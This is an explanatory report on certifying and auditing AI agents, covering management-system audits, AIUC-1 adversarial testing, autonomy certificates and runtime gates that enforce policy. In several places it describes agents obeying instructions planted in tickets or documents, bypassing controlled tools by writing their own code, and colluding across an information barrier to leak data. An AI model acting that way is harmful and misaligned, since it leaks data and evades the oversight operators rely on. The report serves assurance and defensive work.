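# Certifying and auditing deployed AI agents: runtime constraints and execution logs

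## What an agent system consists of, and what certification and audit mean

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that its output can send an email, change a file or make a payment. Firms that deploy agents make claims about them in system documentation and in answers to buyers, for example that a person approves every outgoing email or that the software logs every action. Certification and audit are the established ways for an outsider to check these claims. The vocabulary of certification was developed for manufactured goods, and that of assurance for company accounts. Both need some care when applied to agents, because it is not obvious whether a certificate would cover the model, the software around it, the firm that operates both, or the agent's actions over a past period.

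### How one run proceeds

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model outputs a structured request, the developer's or Anthropic's code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. An agent is a system that repeats this exchange.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a document agent that a firm allows to read one matter folder (the papers for a single client's case), summarise the papers, and email documents. The firm also has an authorisation server, which issues permissions as signed tokens, and a mail gateway, which every external email must pass through. Zhao constructed the case for teaching and ran no agent, so it is useful for reasoning but is not evidence of how often anything happens.

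Suppose an employee asks this agent to summarise the folder and send the summary to the client's outside lawyer. The harness, which is the program that runs the model in a loop, sends the model the request along with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request to call a file-reading tool, with the folder's location as an argument. The harness checks the request against any rules it has and passes it to the tool. The tool reads the files, the harness adds their text to the model's next input, and the model runs again. The model might then request another file. Eventually it replies with a summary and a request to call the email tool with a particular recipient and attachment. The mail system delivers the message and returns a confirmation, which goes to the model like any other result. The loop stops when the model replies without requesting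 a tool.

A run is one execution of this kind, from receiving a task to stopping. The trace is the ordered sequence of steps that actually occurred in the run. The execution log is the written record of the trace. The harness usually writes it, and it can omit a step or get one wrong. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) report seeing runs of anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands.

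### The parts, and what lies outside them

*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) defines a harness by four elements: the loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the limited text the model can see at once, and control mechanisms, at least one of which must work whether or not the model obeys. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops, while a system without the controls still acts, but nobody can tell whether it did what it reported. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for everything the model needs but does not supply, and acknowledges that the literature has no single definition.

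Either definition complicates certification, because the same model in a different harness is a different system, with other tools, other checks and another log. Macedo's list of optional harness components also includes retry logic that can switch to another model after a failure. If that happens, a certificate naming one model would describe only some of the runs.

Tools are the functions through which the model's requests reach files, mail and services. Some run inside the operator's application and some on the model provider's servers. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of web search, which Anthropic runs and whose results come back in the same response. An operator can record each step of a tool it runs itself, but for a tool on the provider's servers, its records depend on what the provider returns. Permissions limit what the tools can reach, such as one folder instead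 of the whole file store. Memory carries information from earlier steps or earlier runs. Approval steps require a person's approval before a proposed action takes effect. These parts, together with the model and the harness, make up the agent system.

Operators govern such a system through policies, which are stated, versioned rules about what the agent may do. A policy can be an instruction in the model's prompt, but Kaptein and colleagues point out that an instruction makes a violation less likely without being able to stop one. A policy that software enforces while the agent runs is a runtime constraint, and the component that allows, blocks or alters a proposed action before it takes effect is a gate.

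The system's environment is everything it reads or acts on but does not contain, such as the documents in the folder, the people who receive the emails, websites, users and other agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counts the model, its memory and its scaffolding as the agent and places tools in the environment. This report counts tools as part of the system because the firm controls them. The firm picks the email tool and sets its limits, but it does not decide what a stranger's reply will contain.

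That difference in control matters because text from the environment becomes part of the model's input. Kaptein and colleagues describe a customer service agent that retrieves a support ticket containing planted instructions, follows them, and discloses account data. A document in the matter folder could contain similar instructions.

The word "agent" can also mean either a general product or an instance of it. Chan and colleagues describe an agent instance as the product set up for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. Two instances of one product can behave differently, so an issuer has to state whether its certificate covers the product or the instance.

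### Certification, audit, attestation and assurance

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the two international standards bodies ISO and IEC, formally defines an audit as obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating that information objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. Someone must set the requirements before the audit begins. The object can be almost anything, such as a product, process, system, claim, person or organisation.

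Attestation is the narrower act of issuing a statement, based on a decision, that the object has met the requirements. Its name depends on who issues it. A provider that attests to its own product makes a declaration. Certification is attestation by a third party, a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. Third-party attestation to a certifier's competence is called accreditation. An outside consultant who audits a provider's agent on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as the first party.

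A certificate is a third party's formal statement that a named object meets a named standard, for a stated scope and period. It can rest on testing or inspection as well as on an audit. An audit need not lead to a certificate, and its finding may be unfavourable. Under ISO/IEC standards, the issuer repeats its checks to keep the certificate valid, a process called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw it. A certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee.

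The standard also distinguishes verification, which confirms a claim about past events, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. This matters for agents because a buyer of the document agent cares mostly about the emails it has yet to send, while an execution log is direct evidence only about those it has already sent.

The term "assurance" comes from accounting. APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), an Australian text, defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers sufficient appropriate evidence to express a conclusion. That conclusion should raise the confidence of intended users other than the party responsible for the matter under examination. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists five elements that every such engagement requires: three separate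 parties (the practitioner, the responsible party and the intended users), a subject that can be assessed, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence and a written report. ICAEW's *The five elements* describes criteria as suitable when they are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

American accountants use "attestation engagement" for the work itself. A glossary from CAMICO, which insures accountants, lists examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures under that heading. In the ISO/IEC sense, which applies to certificates, attestation is the issuing of the statement.

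Both traditions require an object, criteria, evidence and an opinion. Zhao applies this structure to agents almost term for term. The object is the agent's actions over a given period, the criteria come from a specific version of a policy, and the records are the evidence. For the document agent, the object might be every email with an attachment that it sent outside the firm in March, and the criterion might be a numbered policy on who must approve such emails. The claim "our agent is safe" cannot be audited because it specifies no policy, period or record that could settle it. Zhao does not cover materiality (how large an error has to be before it matters), sampling or the auditor's independence, all of which a professional engagement would have to address.

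Whether the evidence for an audit exists depends on how the system was built. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often confuse. In its example, an enterprise agent reads customer records, queries an external service and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and who or what was responsible. Auditability is the system's ability to produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. Auditing is the process of examining that evidence.

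Even a diligent auditor can fail to reach a finding if the log shows that the agent called a database but omits the query. A system can also keep excellent records that nobody examines. Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which is nearly true by definition given what they mean by accountability. A court could still hold the firm liable for the email even if nobody had reconstructed the run.

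### Why ordinary software certification fits agents badly

When certifiers approve a tested build of conventional software, they assume, usually without saying so, that every copy will respond to the same input in the same way as the tested one. Aviation makes this assumption explicit. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the US regulator requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically.

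Agents do not reliably take the same actions when given the same request. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran an agent with only three tools on four models, giving each model the same 200 questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. Ten identical requests produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) examined where the differences arise by having six models each attempt 19 tasks ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to them scored 0.69, falling to 0.52 for loosely specified requests. Yagubyan found that differing arguments did not predict failure at the task, since many were just rephrased searches or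 other date formats. These differences matter more to an auditor, because an email's recipient and attachment are both arguments.

Those two studies used models that are now old. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the latest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. They set the models' randomness to zero wherever the provider allowed it, though floating-point arithmetic and server load still cause small variations. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and consistency improved little over two years while accuracy rose a great deal. The evidence covers two benchmarks with one harness each. Stronger models have appeared since, but the trend gives no particular reason to expect that their consistency has caught up with their accuracy.

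Variation between runs does not by itself rule out a certificate, because ten different routes can all comply with a policy. Rabanser and colleagues accept that identical routes may not be desirable in open-ended creative work. But when runs vary, one compliant test run does not show that the next run will comply.

The choice of tools causes a separate difficulty because an agent chooses its tool calls during the run, and their number varies between runs. A conventional workflow program calls a fixed series of services that a reviewer can read in the code. An agent that can execute code may also write its own function for sending email and so bypass the tool the operator controls. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues regarded this as an emerging problem because most enterprise agents lacked unconstrained code execution at the time. Coding agents come closer to having it because they routinely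 edit files and run commands.

Some violations arise only from a sequence of steps. A database read and an email to someone outside the firm are each harmless alone, but a read followed by such an email may be a leak, which inspecting the steps separately would not reveal. Ordinary access control does not help much here, because it grants or refuses each tool without regard to earlier steps, so an agent with both permissions can carry out the leak.

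Kaptein and colleagues give an example with two agents at a financial institution. An advisory agent reads data on a pending deal and delegates a task to a trading agent on the other side of an information barrier. Together they breach the barrier, even though each stays within its permissions.

An employee or a badly designed program with the same two permissions could leak the same data. But a program's code fixes the order in which it reads data and sends email, so a certifier can inspect those steps before it runs. A certifier cannot do this for the document agent, because its steps are not fixed in advance. The firm cannot solve the problem by removing either permission, because the agent's job is to read documents and email them.

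Chan and colleagues conclude that a certificate should contain only claims that someone can feasibly know to be true, given the state of the science. They doubt that anyone can put useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint, and they warn that claims about future behaviour may go out of date as an agent continues to operate.

Within that limit, a certificate for the document agent might cover any of four things. The first is the operator's processes for selecting, testing, changing and supervising its agents. The second is the agent's behaviour on a set of trial tasks, run before or during deployment. The third is the constraints that software enforces while the agent runs, such as a block on mail to unapproved addresses. The fourth is the record of what the agent did over a stated period.

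## Certifying the operator's processes or the agent's tested behaviour

Firms can already buy two kinds of outside examination for their agents. Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, an American reporting scheme, examine how an organisation runs its systems. An auditor and a testing team for AIUC-1, a newer private standard, examine a particular agent. A vendor can hold all three, and a buyer who treats them as interchangeable will misjudge what the agent is likely to do.

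### Auditing the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for "AI management systems", meaning sets of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide from Sensiba, an American accounting firm that audits against the standard, gives a sample scope statement for an invented company, ABC Corp, which sells an agent called Debra. The certificate in the example covers the management system for ABC Corp's role as Debra's provider. It names Debra, but the auditor has not certified anything the agent does.

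*What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, describes the procedure. The organisation first determines whether it is a provider, a producer or a user of each AI system in scope. If the firm with the document agent had bought it from a vendor, the vendor would be the provider and the firm a user, and each could seek its own certificate. The auditor reviews the documentation and the design of the management system in Stage 1, and evaluates whether the system works in practice in Stage 2. Sensiba lists interviews, system testing and document reviews as ways to collect the evidence. The certificate lasts three years, provided the organisation passes a surveillance audit each year.

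ANAB accredits certification bodies in the United States, and the cybersecurity auditor Schellman (2026) says it was the first firm to gain ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. The accreditation covers the certifier and its methods, not its clients' AI agents.

SOC 2 comes from accounting and produces a report instead of a certificate. A certified public accountant examines the controls at a service organisation, such as a cloud provider, and gives its customers an opinion on whether those controls are "suitably designed and operating effectively", according to Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six months or a year.

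The Type II form is old but suits agents fairly well. Suppose the vendor of the document agent lists, as one of its controls, that a person approves every email with an attachment. The auditor would sample such emails from the period, check each for an approval, and report the exceptions. A buyer would then have fairly specific evidence of whether people approved these emails during those months. But the vendor writes the description of its system and selects the controls meant to satisfy the criteria, so another vendor could obtain a clean report on a similar agent that sends emails without anyone's approval.

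SOC 2 auditors work from the Trust Services Criteria of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which predate agents. In October 2026 the institute opened a consultation on a revision (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Comments close on 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). KPMG predicts in a training webcast announcement, *The future of SOC reporting*, that the new criteria will cover emerging technologies such as AI. For now, auditors have to judge when a client's use of AI is relevant to the examination.

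### Why the certificate survives a change of model

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, received its first ISO/IEC 42001 certification in March 2025. In May 2026, Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reported that an independent auditor had recertified it with zero non-conformities and zero suggestions for improvement. (On the usual three-year cycle the second year's audit would be a surveillance audit, but Microsoft calls it a recertification.)

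Between the two audits, GPT-5 became the product's default model, and customers gained the option to use Anthropic's Claude models instead. The management system also expanded from two AI systems to three, adding Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. If the certificate had certified the tested behaviour of the 2025 product, these changes would have made it worthless.

The certification applied to how Microsoft handles changes such as adding a new model from another company. The auditor evaluated governance, risk assessment, data management, transparency, human oversight and supplier management, which covers such additions. Microsoft puts outside model providers through security and privacy reviews before it integrates their models, and it lets business customers switch those models off. It had also revised the review process, adding a structured search for possible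 harms before release and reserving senior oversight for systems with more impact. AI agents now help Microsoft's engineers with these reviews, though people make the final decisions.

The case for certifying the organisation is strongest where agents change quickly. A test result applies only to the version tested, which may be replaced within a month, but a firm that reviews its suppliers and makes a named person answer for each release will probably cope with the next version too. No certifier could test every agent that Microsoft's customers build in Copilot Studio, but one management system can govern the tool they all use. An audit of the organisation also covers matters that a test of the agent would miss, such as what the supplier may do with customers' data.

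Whether certified firms run better-behaved agents is an empirical question that a clean audit does not settle. A buyer can infer from Copilot's result that Microsoft was following its own procedures in the areas the auditor examined, but not how often Copilot will act on an instruction hidden in a document. A company can follow its review procedure as designed and still approve a release with that weakness.

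Certification leaves another gap when the buyer configures the agent. Microsoft's management system governs Copilot Studio, but a firm that builds its document agent there decides which folder the agent reads and whether it may send email. Most of the danger in that example comes from those two decisions, which Microsoft's certificate doesn't cover.

### Testing one agent under AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that came out of stealth in July 2025 with $15 million in funding and a plan to insure AI agents (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). AIUC-1 is its standard for certifying them. The fullest public account of the standard is AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors the global financial system. It reproduces the requirements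 and controls of the release current at the time, which has 51 requirements in six domains, excluding two that AIUC has retired.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data by task, role and context |
| Security | 10 | Prevent actions beyond the agent's authorised scope |
| Safety | 12 | Test the system internally before deployment |
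| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Name a person who approves each kind of system change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks |

AIUC labels the controls under each requirement "shoulds" or "mays". For the requirement on unsafe tool calls, which bears most directly on the document agent, the "shoulds" are to restrict the agent to approved functions, validate the parameters of a call before it executes, cap the rate of calls and the size of transactions, and monitor and log tool use. Human approval for sensitive operations is a "may", so the document agent could earn the certificate while sending every email without a person's approval, provided it met the other requirements.

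Other optional safeguards that a buyer might take for granted include flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users pause or stop the agent. A vendor must log the system's activity, but keeping a full record of each tool call's parameters and results is optional, as is protecting the log against tampering. The main evidence for the two requirements on misuse is test results from the underlying model's developer, so the vendor need not run those tests itself.

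An assessment begins by setting its scope. Schellman, which now also audits against AIUC-1, says a vendor with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, meaning those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. AIUC's team then compares the vendor's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the standard, and the vendor adds what is missing. Schellman says the process takes most organisations about four to eight weeks.

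An accredited audit firm next collects the evidence. According to Sensiba (2026), its auditors review production code, configuration and logs. This is more thorough than reading policies. If the vendor claims that the document agent can email only addresses on an approved list, the auditor can find the list in the configuration and check the log for messages to anyone else.

AIUC itself runs the technical evaluation, which includes thousands of adversarial prompts. Schellman says that AIUC derives its scenarios from real incidents. The company's submission to the Financial Stability Board describes a hypothetical case in which an agent might issue an unauthorised refund or call the wrong payment tool. The vendor supplies its tool permissions, transaction limits and records of tool calls. The tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions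 outside its remit. The test report gives the pass criterion, findings, repairs and retest results. A comparable test of the document agent would plant an instruction in a case paper telling the agent to send the folder to a stranger.

AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the auditor's material. Six of the requirements call for tests at least every three months, covering adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks, hallucinations and tool calls. The auditor reassesses the controls once a year.

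Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February 2026. In May it certified the agents of Fieldguide, which sells audit software. Sensiba gained provisional accreditation in the summer and then had to pass a witness audit, in which AIUC observed its assessment of Cresta, a customer service platform. Sensiba announced its full accreditation on 4 November. The AICPA had partnered with AIUC in October. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners describe the result as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the offering as a combination of the two examinations. SOC 2 covers general controls over customer data and AIUC-1 covers risks peculiar to agents, so combining them makes sense. The AICPA's involvement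 also gives AIUC-1 the backing of an established professional body, which it had lacked. AIUC, which also sells insurance for the agents it certifies, still accredits the auditors itself, and no equivalent of ANAB oversees it.

AIUC-1 is attractive because testers attack the product the buyer will use, with its own tools and permissions. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might confirm that a vendor has a procedure for dealing with planted instructions without learning that the agent obeys them. AIUC-1 testing is also quarterly, far more frequent than the annual visits in ISO/IEC 42001's three-year cycle.

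A good result shows that one configuration withstood the attacks AIUC tried, on the days it tried them. A later run may turn out differently if it faces an untested attack or takes an unusual route. How tightly thousands of passed tests can bound the failure rate depends on how closely the tests resemble actual use.

The vendor may also change the agent between tests. AIUC-1 requires formal approval for a new model, a material change to the main prompt, the removal of a guardrail, or another change that moves evaluation scores by about ten per cent. It also requires internal testing before such a change goes live, but the next outside test may be almost three months away. A buyer can partly make up for this delay by asking for the results of the latest quarterly test and a list of the changes since.

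Vendors sometimes claim more for their certification than AIUC does, and more than the procedure supports. Fieldguide (2026) announced that its certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in demanding audit work. Two months later, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that neither "certification" nor "assurance" should imply a guarantee of safety.

### The vendor chooses what counts as the agent

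Cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser argues in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard has a central gap. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. The vendor also has discretion over the tools, data flows and deployment context.

The vendor of the document agent might sell it with an optional tool for running code. It could submit the version without that tool, pass, and advertise a certified product without lying. A customer who switched on code execution would be running an agent that AIUC had never tested. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to assume that a scope as vague as "the agent" leaves out what they use.

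Other standards also let vendors choose the scope, as AIUC-1 does. Zeltser says the problem carries over from SOC 2, and ABC Corp's scope statement shows that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate depends on a similar choice. Somebody has to set the scope, and the vendor knows the product best. An open definition also lets one standard cover a voice assistant, a coding tool and a sales platform. But vendor-chosen scope has worse consequences for agents than for most software, because one extra tool can change what the whole system can do. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, an entry in a public register of certified services, describes AIUC-1 as verifying "a specific AI system or product". But a product may contain several agents, or one agent in many configurations.

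AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board does not mention Zeltser, but parts of it amount to a reply. It states that AIUC-1 applies to "identified agentic systems", and that capabilities, architecture and deployment context determine the scope of an assessment. It proposes defining an AI agent as a software system or component that pursues an externally set goal and can, with some autonomy, choose, order and carry out actions. An agentic system would be everything through which such agents operate, including their tools, permissions, memory and human oversight. The submission also defines an "operating envelope" as the authorised tasks, users, data, tools, counterparties and limits within which an institution has approved a use of AI.

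Requiring every AIUC-1 certificate to state its operating envelope in those terms would answer most of the objection, because buyers could then compare the listed tools with the ones they had switched on. But AIUC offers these definitions for the Board's glossary and recommends that financial institutions record the envelope in their own reviews. The requirements and controls in the July release of AIUC-1 define neither "AI agent" nor "operating envelope".

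AIUC and its critic nearly agree on the practical point. The submission recommends telling banks that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled where the bank runs it. It also lists changes that should make an institution reassess an agent, including new tools, new permissions and a new model version. A firm using a certified document agent would therefore still need to check its own folder permissions and email settings.

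### Certificates that state their own limits

Two research proposals would write the limits of the agent into the certificate itself.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of agent autonomy by the role left to the user. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the two collaborate, and at level 3 the agent leads but consults the user. At level 4 the user steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user can only watch and press an emergency off-switch.

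On this account, an agent's autonomy is separate from what its tools let it do. An agent that can only call a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while a much more powerful one may stop for permission at every step. A developer can therefore choose the level of autonomy, and a third party can certify that choice.

The proposed autonomy certificate is a digital document that gives the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a specified model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The issuing body runs private tests and, if the results support the argument, grants the certificate, which other developers and agents can read. A change to the agent's specification or environment can invalidate the certificate. The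 developer must then renew it, perhaps through a faster process if the change is minor.

Feng and colleagues also sketch a test called assisted evaluation. The tester sets a success threshold and first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. An agent that meets the threshold is at level 5. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks with the help appropriate to level 4, such as approving or rejecting proposals, then with the help appropriate to level 3, and so on. The agent's level is the first one at which it meets the threshold.

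This test does not fit the certificate very well. The certificate is supposed to cap the agent's independence, but the test measures the least help the agent needs to succeed, which is closer to a measure of capability. A document agent that can summarise a folder and email the summary unaided would pass the first round and rate as level 5, even if its ordinary harness holds every email until a person approves it. An agent that needs help might also carry on without asking for it. Feng and colleagues present the procedure as an early idea and report no trial of it, so a working version may not have these faults.

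A sound level 4 certificate would give the firm reason to expect the agent to seek approval before sending a consequential email on its next run. The firm would still not know whether the email was correct or whether the person approving it would read it. Feng and colleagues warn that users may approve requests without thinking, and they note that an agent that can earn money after one easy approval is about as risky as one that needs none.

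Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, specify much more. Their starting point is an "operational envelope" with five parts:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Π is the set of permitted actions, Σ the subject areas in which the agent may reason, Φ the safety properties that must always hold, Γ the regulations that apply, and Λ the level of autonomy, on the paper's own scale from L0 (the agent only suggests) to L3 (it acts alone and reports afterwards). In the paper's worked example, a compliance agent at a financial firm may flag suspicious activity, file reports with the authorities and escalate a case, but it may not approve a loan or execute a trade. One of its safety properties is that it never tells a customer that it has reported them.

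A trace complies with the envelope if, at every step, the action belongs to Π, the subject lies within Σ, and every property in Φ and every rule in Γ holds. An auditor can check this condition, but it applies to each step separately, so it would catch a leak made up of a permitted read followed by a permitted email only if the description of the email step included what the agent had already read.

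The test scenarios come from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts, roles, metrics and regulations. For each regulation, the software generates at least one case where the agent should apply the rule and one where it should detect a breach. If the regulation has a numerical threshold, such as the $10,000 above which American banks must report a cash transaction, the software adds cases just above and just below it. Some scenarios test business calculations, and others test whether the agent resists injected instructions and attempts to talk it out of a compliance check. A higher autonomy level requires more scenarios and a higher pass mark. The resulting Trust Certificate is machine-readable, ties the evidence to one version of the agent, and carries a verdict of Approved, Conditional or Rejected.

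Tuan and Sanyal's trial at a Vietnamese bank shows why testing the configured system is worthwhile. They ran an agent in shadow mode, alongside the bank's real process, to screen new customers against sanctions lists. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two people on a United Nations list. The simulation showed that the cause was a romanisation rule that dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. An evaluation of the language model alone would have missed this, and an audit of the bank's policies probably would have too.

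The controlled study is less encouraging than the anecdote. It compared four ways of getting a language model to write test scenarios. The model received the agent's role and industry, either alone or with invented user personas, unstructured text from the ontology, or the ontology in structured form. In the structured condition, Tuan and Sanyal withheld 30 per cent of the ontology so that the scenarios would not be judged only against the material used to generate them. The pilot covered financial technology, banking, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam, with 1,800 scenarios, 125 regulatory requirements and 25 injected faults.

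Scenarios from the structured ontology covered 48.3 per cent of the regulatory requirements, significantly more than the 33.1 per cent covered by scenarios built from personas, which Tuan and Sanyal describe as the dominant method. The pattern recurred across three model families, with 5,400 scenarios in total. The ontology's lead over simpler methods, plain prompting and prompting with retrieved text, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pilot therefore gives no firm reason to put the effort into building an ontology when a short prompt might produce a test suite about as good.

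Even the best method left about half of the requirements without a test. A language model did the judging, and Tuan and Sanyal leave the comparison with human judges to future work. More fundamentally, coverage measures the test suite. The reported figures do not show whether agents with an Approved verdict later break fewer rules than agents without one, which is what a bank would most want to know.

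An Approved verdict is thus evidence that one version of an agent handled the scenarios the generator happened to produce. The envelope remains useful after testing because an operator can compare each new action with the permitted set, either while the agent runs or later from its log.

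## Certifying the constraints enforced while the agent runs

If the document agent emails no strangers in a thousand trial runs, a certifier learns that it tends not to email them. The certifier can make a stronger claim if the firm's mail gateway refuses external addresses that are not on an approved list. They can read the list and the code that checks it, and confirm that external mail has no other way out of the firm. If these checks pass, the agent cannot email a stranger, whichever model it uses and whatever instructions appear in a case paper.

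It is easier to certify a gate outside the model than the model itself. Nobody can predict a model's choices by reading its parameters, so evidence about them is statistical. A gate's rules are usually short enough to read, its code can give the same answer to the same input every time, and a computer can check proofs about some gates. The assurance also still holds if the model is replaced, because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well. But it covers only what the gate checks, so a gateway that checks only recipients would deliver a badly wrong summary to an approved lawyer.

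### The reference monitor

The idea long predates language models. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a component that checks programs' attempts to use resources, and called it a reference monitor. Every attempt must go through the monitor, the programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its own gate for agents as a reference monitor.

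Many agent frameworks run guardrails, such as filters or self-criticism steps, inside the agent's own process, where they cannot meet these requirements. Kaptein and colleagues object that an agent able to write code could in principle bypass these guardrails, and that nobody can audit or update them separately from the agent. They also distinguish enforced compliance, where no action takes effect without passing through the gate, from voluntary compliance, where the agent consults the gate but can skip the call. A certifier can verify only enforced compliance.

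The requirement that every attempt go through the gate is probably the hardest one to meet for agents. A check on the email tool covers only that tool. The mail gateway covers more, because all external email has to pass through it, whatever program sent it, but an agent that can also run code might upload the same document to a website. A certificate for the gateway would therefore have to list the effects the gateway controls, in this case external email, and state whether the firm has closed the other routes and, if so, how.

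The requirement of small size also applies to the gateway's trusted computing base, which is all the parts of the system that must work correctly for its guarantees to hold. This includes the operating system the gateway runs on and whatever software maintains the approved list, so a ten-line rule can depend on millions of lines of other code.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

An approved list is a simple rule because the gate needs only the address to apply it. Kaptein and colleagues want gates to handle rules about whole runs, such as a ban on external email after the agent has read confidential data. They define a policy as a function that the gate evaluates before each action:

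π(agent, steps so far, proposed action, organisational state) → a number from 0 to 1

The output is the probability that the action would violate the policy. "Agent" covers the agent's identity and registered details, such as its purpose, owner and risk class. "Organisational state" covers facts that no single run contains, such as which other agents have read data from one side of an information barrier. The examples differ in how much of this information the gate needs.

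| Rule | What the gate needs to know | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's definition matches the registered version | The agent's identity | 0 or 1, before the run starts |
| A person has approved before any external action by a high-risk agent | The agent's risk class, steps so far, proposed action | 0 or 1 |
| No sensitive data leaves the firm | Steps so far, proposed action, recorded sensitivity of the data | Rises with the most sensitive data read so far |
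| No agent crosses an information barrier | All four inputs | 0 or 1 |
| The run stops at a maximum length | Number of steps so far | Rises to 1 at the maximum |

Static access control is a limited case of this scheme. It considers only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it returns 0 for the document agent's email whether or not the agent accessed a confidential file first. A prompt can tell the agent never to email confidential papers without approval, but it falls outside the scheme because no component evaluates that rule when the model proposes the email.

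On this account, human approval is a step that a rule can require. The rule has to specify when to ask for approval and what to show the person. Kaptein and colleagues doubt that someone reviewing a large amount of context under time pressure provides real oversight.

They require the function to be deterministic, which matters for certification because an auditor can recompute the verdict months later from the steps so far, the proposed action and the organisational state at that moment, and get the same number. A gate that uses a second language model to judge the action loses this property. The gate can also stay fast because it doesn't have to reread a run of thousands of steps. At each step it can update a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity reached, whether an approval has occurred and the number of steps.

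The scheme's structure is more convincing than its probabilities. The rule on sensitive data divides the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed by the maximum on the scale. On a four-level scale, any external email sent after the agent accesses a level 3 file scores 0.75, whether or not the email contains anything from the file. The score reflects how bad a leak could be, but is little guide to how likely one is. The scheme then combines rules by multiplying the probabilities that each is respected and subtracting the product from 1, so scores of 0.75 and 0.2 give 1 − (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.8. This is the true probability of at least one violation only if the rules fail independently, and rules about the same email probably don't. Kaptein and colleagues list calibration as an open problem. They expect most of the rules organisations need to be simple thresholds that return 0 or 1, and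 a certifier would do well to start with those.

The proposal is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its three authors work at a company, Kyvvu, and one of those two also works at Eindhoven University of Technology. According to the proposal, a firm cannot always put a gate in place. The buyer of a hosted agent may receive logs of its actions but be unable to intercept them beforehand. In that case, the same rules can only detect violations after the fact.

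In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) built something close to this for four principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and the right to erasure. Their running example is a shopping assistant that can look up customers, issue refunds and send marketing email. The consent rule requires a record of marketing consent to appear in the run before any marketing email. Only the application's consent form can create that record, so a customer's remark in the chat that they agreed yesterday has no effect.

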